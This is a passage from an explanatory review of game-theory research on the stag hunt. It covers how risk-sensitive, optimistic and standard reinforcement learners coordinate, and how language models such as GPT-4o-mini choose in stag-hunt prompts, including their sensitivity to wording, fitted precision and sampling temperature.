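The order of the results suggests that they are not just chance. If each run were a coin toss, the chance that the three most risk-averse settings listed in the text would all end on hares and the two least risk-averse on stags would be 1 in 32. It is more puzzling that the risk-neutral agents earned less than the mildly risk-averse ones, because risk aversion has no obvious way to help a pair that already hunts stags. This difference may be due to chance variation in a single run.

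#### The grid is not the payoff table

Neither action is risk-dominant in the payoff table, although the paper calls joint hare the risk-dominant outcome. On the grid, hare has an advantage because it takes less time to fetch. If a round with hares takes 6 steps and a round with stags takes 10, hare hunters earn 0.33 each per step and joint stag hunters earn 0.40. If a failed stag hunt also takes 10 steps, stag is the better choice only if the partner also brings a stag at least 83% of the time, compared with 50% in the payoff table.

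Each agent also observes what its partner is carrying, which makes the stag safer because a stag carrier can keep its distance or swap if its partner has a hare. This feature and the previous one have opposite effects on the stag's risk, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

### Disturbed and unfamiliar partners

Agents that do well with their training partner may have learned habits that work only with that partner. Researchers check for this with cross-play, which pairs an agent with a partner it has not met or changes the familiar partner's behaviour. Gonzales and colleagues replaced the partner's move, with some probability, with a fixed action such as always walking in one direction.

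On the grid, the strongly risk-averse agents kept most of their return at every level of disturbance, while the returns of the stag hunters fell sharply. This is expected, because a hare gives the same reward whatever the partner carries. But Gonzales and colleagues measure robustness as the share of its undisturbed return that each pair keeps, which favours pairs that start with low returns. A stag pair that starts at 60 has to lose more than two thirds of its return before it earns less than a hare pair that keeps all of its 20. An engineer choosing between the two would want to know at what level of disturbance this happens.

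The second test environment was Overcooked, in which two agents share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, collect the cooked soup on a plate and deliver it for a reward of 20. All RQE and QRE agents reached similar returns in self-play, but the Nash agents learned more slowly. When a disturbance replaced 30% of the partner's moves, the moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while the Nash, risk-neutral and least risk-averse agents kept less than 40%.

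Overcooked has no safe action like hunting hare, so caution can't mean giving up on the joint task. The result fits the theory of joint effort, in which a risk-averse agent does more of the work in case its partner does too little.

Gonzales and colleagues also paired agents trained by different algorithms, but only in Overcooked. The RQE agents earned at least as much as their unfamiliar partners, and at moderate risk aversion about two to three times as much as a Nash partner. This comparison is weaker than it looks because both agents receive the same reward for each delivery, so their earnings can differ only through the smaller rewards for intermediate steps such as putting an onion in the pot. Higher earnings therefore show that an agent did more of the preparation, but the pair may not have delivered more soup.

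The same test is more important for the stag hunt than for Overcooked. An agent trained to hunt stags gets nothing at first when paired with one trained to hunt hares, and the interesting question is whether either adapts.

### Three studies of one balanced game

Two other recent studies trained agents on stag hunts. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) compared seven learning methods. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) paired ordinary learners with simulated humans. Both, like the grid experiment, used payoffs with a threshold belief of exactly one half.

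| Study | Stag against stag | Stag against hare | Hare against stag | Hare against hare | Loss from leaving joint stag | Loss from leaving joint hare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gonzales and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shi and colleagues | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Waldner and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These games are almost the same. Shi's is the hare-2 game with a bonus of 1 whenever the partner hunts the stag, which leaves every best reply unchanged. Waldner's is the hare-2 game with the payoffs halved and the same bonus added. In all three games, hare is the maximin action but not the risk-dominant one.

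Joint stag in a balanced game is hard to interpret. An agent that reaches it may be seeking the highest joint payoff. It may instead follow risk dominance, which favors neither action in a balanced game, and have settled on stag because of some small influence. In the hare-3 game, the first agent would still hunt the stag and the second would hunt the hare.

#### Seven learning methods

Shi and colleagues trained each method 30 times from different starting points. The table shows the average final probability of hunting the stag.

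| Method | How it learns | Player 1 | Player 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MGM-E-NES | Tries random variations, keeps what scores well, and checks progress against a reference opponent | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| PureNES | The same, without the reference opponent | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Deep policy gradient | Adjusts a neural network in the direction of higher reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OGDA | Takes gradient steps that anticipate the next gradient | 0.60 | 0.60 |
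| LOLA | Takes gradient steps that allow for the partner's learning | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Fictitious play | Chooses the best reply to the partner's past behaviour | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| PSRO | Builds up a list of strategies by adding best replies | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Each run ended entirely on stag or entirely on hare, so the averages are the share of runs that ended on stag. OGDA's 0.60 means that 18 of its 30 runs ended on stag and 12 on hare. OGDA, LOLA and fictitious play were all close to the 50% that the simple calculation gives for a balanced game with random starts. PSRO did clearly worse.

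Three methods reached joint stag in all 30 runs. The search by random variation must lean towards stag in this game. The reference opponent, the paper's main contribution, cannot explain the result because the version without it did just as well. The starting points cannot explain it either, because PureNES and OGDA began each run from the same ones. It is unknown whether the search would still lean towards stag if hare were worth more.

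Deep policy gradient also reached the stag outcome in every run, but it failed to coordinate on the target outcome of a second coordination game in half of its runs. Shi and colleagues infer that this stag hunt may have been unusually favourable to the algorithm.

#### Simulated humans

Waldner and colleagues modelled humans with prospect theory, in which people judge payoffs as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains and misjudge probabilities. They paired an ordinary Q-learner, a prospect-theory learner and an "aware human" that knew the payoffs from the start in every combination. In the one-off game, most pairings ended with both agents choosing stag.

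Half of the pairings include an aware human, an agent whose rule makes it hunt the stag every time. For each of its actions, it works out the partner's best reply, then picks the action with the better result. The best reply to stag is stag, which gives 3, and the best reply to hare is hare, which gives 1. It would hunt the stag even if the threshold belief were 99%, and a learner paired with it soon finds that hunting the stag gives the higher payoff.

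The other three pairings contain only learners, and each ran with three ways of setting the reference point. Two prospect-theory learners settled on stag in two of the three settings and chose each action half the time in the third. A prospect-theory learner paired with a Q-learner settled on stag in two settings and hare in the third. Two Q-learners always settled on hare.

Loss aversion probably didn't make the agents bolder, since the prospect-theory calculation changed which action looked better in at most about 0.4% of decisions in the stag hunt. The two kinds of learner also store different information. The Q-learner stores one value for each of its own actions, so every failed hunt lowers its value for stag. The prospect-theory learner stores a value for each combination of both agents' actions, along with a belief about the partner, so a failed hunt lowers its confidence in the partner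 but not its estimate of the payoff when both hunt stag.

The Q-learners probably failed because an agent that updates only the action it took will abandon an action after a run of bad luck and rarely try it again. Stag, which pays 3 or 0, produces worse runs than hare, which pays 2 or 1, and this is enough to make the agents favor hare when the average payoffs are equal. Q-learners that could remember the previous two rounds did not develop this preference. They valued the two actions equally and hunted the stag about half the time.

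#### Unbalanced payoffs

There is less evidence from games in which hare is risk-dominant, but it suggests that ordinary learners choose hare. In Tang's monster game, an agent that ignores distances should join the hunt only if its partner does so more than 57% of the time, and standard methods ended up eating apples, the safe option. Chasparis's plain learning automata also chose hare in a game where the threshold was 60%, though those with aspirations did not.

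A direct test would take little compute. A researcher could run Shi's seven methods with hares worth 1, 2 and 3, thirty times each, and count the runs that end on stag. As the hare's value rises, that share should fall from about 88% to 12% for gradient learners, but stay near 100% for a method that actually optimizes for the payoff-dominant outcome.

### Optimistic learners

An agent that gives good outcomes extra weight has a lower threshold belief. Researchers who study cooperative agents use the term relative overgeneralisation for the problem of an agent judging an action by its payoffs with all the partners it has met, including incompetent ones, instead of its payoff with a competent partner. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier remedies, most of which reduce the effect of bad outcomes.

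Hysteretic Q-learning does this with two learning rates, a high one for outcomes better than expected and a low one for outcomes worse than expected. Let κ be the ratio of the low rate to the high one. In the hare-3 game, the agent's estimate of the stag settles where upward and downward corrections balance, at

4p / (p + κ(1 − p)),

and this exceeds 3 when p is above 3κ/(1 + 3κ). With κ = 1 the threshold is the usual 0.75. With κ = 1/3 it is 0.5, so an agent facing a random partner is indifferent, and with κ = 0.1 it is 0.23.

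Zhang and colleagues replace such rules of thumb with risk-seeking based on the entropic measure. The imagined adversary of the RQE becomes an imagined ally, who shifts the partner's behaviour in the agent's favour but incurs a penalty for each change. If the partner hunts the stag half the time and τ is −1, the ally raises the probability to 0.98 with a penalty of 0.60. The stag is then worth 3.33, more than a hare at 3. The two are worth the same when τ is about −0.61, which is also the cutoff in the population model with equally likely mistakes.

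In tests on cooperative benchmarks, the risk-seeking learners coordinated more reliably than both risk-neutral learners and earlier optimistic methods. All agents in these games receive the same reward, so one agent's failed attempt to cooperate hurts its partner too, whereas in a stag hunt the hare hunter loses nothing when the other player hunts stag alone. The results therefore support the mechanism but are weaker evidence of how often selfish agents would coordinate on hunting stag.

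*Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (2023) tests several learning methods in a repeated stag hunt, using five random seeds for each. Only a risk-seeking method that rewards agents for exploring actions with potentially very high payoffs reliably reached full cooperation. LOLA came second but did not cooperate stably. Another risk-seeking method, which skewed how it sampled its own predictions of future reward, never learned to hunt the stag. The outcome therefore depends on how a method seeks risk as well as whether it does.

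Optimism can also lower an agent's payoff. A hysteretic agent with κ = 0.1 will keep hunting the stag with a partner who joins the hunt only a quarter of the time, earning 1 per round when it could have had 3. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that risk-seeking agents beat risk-neutral ones in a one-step cooperative game, but that this does not generally hold in longer, more complex games, where agents must eventually stop exploring and use what they have learned. If optimism fades during training, however, the threshold rises back to 0.75, and a pair that has learned to hunt the stag must by then be doing so with a probability well above that.

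Optimism also works less well when the agents disagree about which outcome is best. Mohammadi and colleagues simulated two populations of 100 agents, where coordinating on action 1 gave the first population 7 and the second 5, and coordinating on action 2 gave them 4 and 6. The more risk-seeking the first population was, the more of the 250 runs per setting ended with coordination on action 1, its preferred outcome. The simulation provides little evidence about rare mistakes, since each run had 1,500 revisions and the probability of a mistake in each was about 0.00005. Almost every run moved from the 50-50 start to the nearer equilibrium, as a pair of independent learners does.

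For agents that must stay at the stag with a noisy partner, Ganguly and colleagues recommend a different kind of caution. Ordinary risk aversion would only raise the threshold belief, so their algorithm leaves the payoffs alone and takes smaller learning steps when the partner is hard to predict. It multiplies each step by

1 / (1 + β p̂(1 − p̂)),

where p̂ is a running estimate of how often the partner hunts the stag and β sets the strength of the caution.

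Ganguly and colleagues report that cooperation stayed near 100% under severe partner noise, while it collapsed among risk-neutral and prosocial learners. Shorter steps help most against temporary noise, because the partner may settle down before the agent has drifted far. They do not change the direction of the average step, so an agent whose partner stays below the threshold will still end up hunting hares, but later. The delay is also modest unless β is large, since at β = 1 the formula never shortens a step by more than a fifth. Ganguly and colleagues found that the method fails when the partner's behaviour changes too much, so they made β adjust itself during training.

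## Language models as players

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are trained on text that includes Rousseau's story of the stag hunt and decades of lecture notes about it, whereas the agents on the grid started with no information about the game. Experimenters describe the payoffs in a prompt and ask the model for a choice. They repeat the prompt many times because the model can answer differently each time.

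### Two names for one game

*The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking* (DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played a stag hunt that Gary Charness and Matthew Jackson had run with people in 2009. Stag pays 9 against stag and 1 against hare, while hare always pays 8. The threshold belief is therefore 7/8, and hare is both the risk-dominant and the maximin action. In each of 500 sessions, two copies of the model played 15 rounds and saw the earlier choices before each round.

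The model chose stag 61% of the time, almost exactly as often as people had. The researchers then replaced "Stag" and "Hare" with "Option A" and "Option B", kept the payoffs, and ran 150 more sessions. Stag choices fell to 1%. Short additions to the prompt with the original names also had large effects:

| Prompt | Stag choices |
| --- | --- |
| Actions named Stag and Hare | 61% |
| Actions named Option A and Option B | 1% |
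| Stag and Hare, "You are an extroverted person" | 100% |
| Stag and Hare, "You are a competitive person" | 18% |
| Stag and Hare, "You are an introverted person" | 13% |
| Stag and Hare, choosing on behalf of a pair | 76% |

In the last row people went the other way, with about 44% choosing stag when they decided for a pair.

With neutral names, the model's choices fit both risk dominance and maximin, which select the same action under these payoffs, but with the animal names they fit neither. Both copies chose stag in 59% of rounds and both chose hare in 37%, and pairs that had settled on one action kept choosing it. The 61% stag rate is therefore mostly an average over pairs that always chose stag and pairs that always chose hare.

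No model in which choices depend only on payoffs can produce both 61% and 1% from the same game. The animal names may call up textbook discussions in which joint stag is the good outcome, or "stag" may sound like the better prize. The neutral version also always listed stag as Option A, so a general bias towards Option B would look like caution. Shuffling the labels would remove this problem.

GPT-4o-mini may be unusually sensitive to wording. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested models on one bluffing game described in three ways. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description and 65–67% under the two plainer ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, bluffed about 59% of the time under all three. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o-mini, so its stag rates are more useful as a caution about method than as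 a prediction of how current models behave.

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, set the stag hunt and three other games in stories such as a diplomatic summit or a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times. GPT-3.5 responded mainly to the story, while GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 responded to both the story and the payoffs.

Some prompts even recommend an answer. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a stag hunt in which stag pays 20 if all ten agents choose it and 0 otherwise, while hare pays 12. Stag is worth choosing only if the chance that all nine others choose it is above 60%. If they choose independently, each must be about 94% likely to choose stag. The prompt also says that when the group coordinates on stag, "everyone earns far more than by hunting Hare". A high stag rate under this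 prompt could be due to that sentence.

Instructions about risk have the same weakness. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) adds "You are risk averse" to a stag-hunt prompt and counts how many of the model's 15 choices are hare. This measures whether the model links the phrase to the safer choice. Estimating τ would require the model to choose between gambles with known odds, like those Al-Ubaydli gave people.

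Neutral labels do not fully remove familiarity. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) labels the actions A and B to make models reason from the payoffs, but the payoff table also appears in textbooks. Presenting the game as a task disguises it better. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses a task with the structure of a stag hunt, in which two teammates each choose between a costly query and local work. Both get 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both work locally. If only one queries, it gets −0.10 and its partner gets 0.50. An agent that deviates alone loses 0.05 when both query and 0.45 when both work locally. The threshold belief is therefore 0.90, meaning that querying has the higher expected payoff only if the agent believes its partner will query with probability above 0.90.

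### Many models at once

The largest comparison is Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. It covers 25 models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 38 games with shuffled neutral labels. Two are stag hunts of ten rounds:

| Game | Stag against stag | Stag against hare | Hare against stag | Hare against hare | Threshold belief |
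| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Risky | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |

Hare is risk-dominant in both stag hunts. Affonso reports the share of rounds in which the two players' choices match, pooled over six coordination games, which ranges from 62% to 85% across the models. Two players who always choose hare match in every round, so this share cannot be used to tell whether the models follow payoff dominance or risk dominance. One of the six games is matching pennies, in which one player wants the choices to differ. Affonso has published every round of play, so anyone could calculate how often the models chose stag.

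The models differed far more in the cooperation games, most of which are prisoner's dilemmas or shared-cost problems. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates do not predict how often a model hunts the stag. A selfish model defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever its partner does, but in a stag hunt it will hunt the stag if it expects its partner to.

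Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played 13 one-shot games, three of them of the stag-hunt type, 30 times each. The researchers fitted a truncated quantal response model, in which players reason to different depths. Players of depth 0 choose at random, and deeper players respond to a mixture of all the shallower ones, using the logit rule with a precision proportional to depth.

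GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest fitted depths in all three stag-hunt games, between 3.5 and 4.2. The two models' estimates are identical, probably because they made the same choices. GPT-4o's fitted depths were between 0.1 and 1.5.

In a stag hunt, this depth score is hard to interpret as a measure of reasoning ability. A depth-1 player assumes its partner chooses at random, so it leans towards the risk-dominant action, as does every deeper player. A language model that always chooses stag scores as a very deep reasoner in a game where a hare is worth 1. In the game where a hare is worth 3, the truncated model can never predict a stag share above one half, so the best fit to the same behaviour is random choice, with a depth of zero.

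Jia and colleagues also have too little data to separate the two parameters they estimate for each game, average depth of reasoning and sensitivity to payoffs. In a symmetric two-action game, 30 runs yield only one number, the share of stag choices. If that share is 20% in the hare-3 game, an average depth of 0.92 with extreme sensitivity fits it exactly, and so does a depth of 2 with lower sensitivity.

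Prompting models to reason step by step greatly changed some of their scores. In the basic stag-hunt game, DeepSeek-V3's depth score rose from 0.18 to 3.27, while Claude 3 Opus's fell from 3.39 to 0.27. Each change may reflect better or worse reasoning, or only a switch between hunting stag and hunting hare.

Thirty separate answers also involve no learning, since each comes from a new conversation. GPT-4o-mini adjusts somewhat to its partner within a 15-round session but carries nothing over to the next, so these sessions cannot test the theories in which a population's mistakes accumulate over a long history.

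### Estimating a precision

To estimate λ for a language model, a researcher asks the same question many times in separate conversations and records the share q of stag answers. If Δ is stag's expected advantage, the logit rule gives

λ = ln(q/(1 − q)) / Δ.

λ is hard to estimate because Δ depends on the probability the model assigns to its partner choosing stag. DeAngelo and colleagues' experiment allows a rough calculation because it also paired GPT-4o-mini with programs that chose at random. One program chose stag half the time. Against it, stag pays 5 on average and hare pays 8, so Δ is −3. GPT-4o-mini chose stag 36% of the time, which gives a λ of 0.19.

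The other program hunted the stag 7/8 of the time, which makes the two actions equally good. Logit predicts 50% stag at every λ, but the model chose it 74% of the time. If the model also has a fixed leaning towards stag, which adds a constant to the log-odds, the two observations give a leaning of 1.05 and a λ of 0.54. This leaning is equivalent to adding about 2 points to the payoff of stag. The fit is necessarily perfect because it has two parameters and two observations, but it shows that ignoring such a leaning can make an estimate of λ wrong by a factor of three.

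*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces two problems in studying how three open models play games. The prompt states the partner's policy, so the researchers do not have to guess the model's beliefs. They put each of 100 scenarios per game to the models ten times and estimate both the precision and a lapse rate, which is how often a model's answer ignores the payoffs. Otherwise, a few lapses in easy cases would make a model seem insensitive to payoffs everywhere.

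Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated λ for five models in their bluffing game and got values from 0.53 for Claude Haiku to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. These estimates are weak evidence that payoffs drove the choices, because a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had also reported a λ of 1.10 for Kimi K2, a reasoning model, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They withdrew it after finding that 1,498 of the model's 1,920 answers were empty because it had used up its word limit while reasoning. The software had recorded every empty answer as a defection.

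In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) collected 201,600 one-shot choices from six versions of GPT-5 in twelve games, none of them a stag hunt. They fitted the choices with an equilibrium that allows players' actions to be correlated and gives each action its own tolerance for error. Overall, it fits play between the GPT-5 versions better than logit QRE does. The closer fit could come from the theory's flexibility, because a game with two players and two actions each has four tolerances but only three independent outcome frequencies to fit.

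### Temperature is a different kind of noise

Language models produce text one token, or word fragment, at a time. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the software picks one with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the sampling temperature. If the answer is a single token, the odds of stag over hare are

e^((stag's score − hare's score)/T).

A language model with temperature T chooses each answer with probability proportional to exp(score/T). This has the same form as the logit rule with λ = 1/T, but the scores depend on the action names, the order of the options and everything else in the prompt, as well as the payoffs. A logit player approaches the best reply as λ grows, while a language model approaches its highest-scoring answer as T falls to zero, even if that answer is the worse action. A model that gives the word "stag" the highest score will then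 choose it every time, even with a partner who always chooses hare.

*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) fitted λ to a language model's choices in a decision problem at three temperatures. The fitted λ was close to infinite at T = 0, 13.25 at T = 0.5 and 8.93 at T = 1. If temperature only rescaled a fixed gap in scores, halving T from 1 to 0.5 would have doubled λ to 17.9.

One reason for a shortfall is that models often write some reasoning before they answer. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) explains that temperature affects every token, so it changes both the reasoning and the final choice. It can therefore shift the average answer as well as spread the answers out.

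Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected all their data at temperature T = 1, and they point out that their estimates of λ mix the models' preferences with the randomness of sampling. Separating the two would require measuring the scores of individual tokens. Until then, an estimate of λ for a language model is specific to the prompt, the payoff scale and the temperature.

### People and machines together

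When people and language models play together, people's beliefs about the model matter as much as the model's choices. Zhao and colleagues' human–AI games cannot show those beliefs, because the researchers combined choices collected separately, and people and models never played each other.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, studied GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the battle of the sexes, where both players want to match but each prefers a different outcome. Neither pure equilibrium is payoff-dominant or, with symmetric payoffs, risk-dominant. People usually solve the repeated game by taking turns, but GPT-4 did badly with a partner who alternated. In later work with human partners, the researchers had the model predict the other player's move before choosing its own. According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this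 improved coordination and made people more likely to think they were playing with a person.

The evidence on whether people expect a language model to hunt the stag is indirect and mixed. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people tried to pick the number closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average. Fully rational players would all choose zero, and people chose zero more often against language models than against other people. Those who chose zero mentioned the models' reasoning ability and willingness to cooperate. Only willingness to cooperate is a reason to expect a partner to hunt the stag, because a perfectly rational partner may hunt either the stag or the hare.

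Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found in a large online experiment that people trusted, cooperated and coordinated less when ChatGPT made their partner's decision. They showed no such reaction when they were unsure whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding.

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) had people play an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot. This game resembles a stag hunt because joint cooperation can be an equilibrium when players care enough about future rounds. A single exchange of messages beforehand raised cooperation from 49% to 84%. When they could communicate before every round, people cooperated with the chatbot at least as much as with another person. Their most common strategy was unconditional cooperation with the chatbot and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, with another person.

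The same study proposes asking people directly how they think an AI partner will play. Even an attentive person might find this hard to answer, because GPT-4o-mini hunts the stag 61% or 1% of the time, depending on the wording of a prompt that the person never sees.
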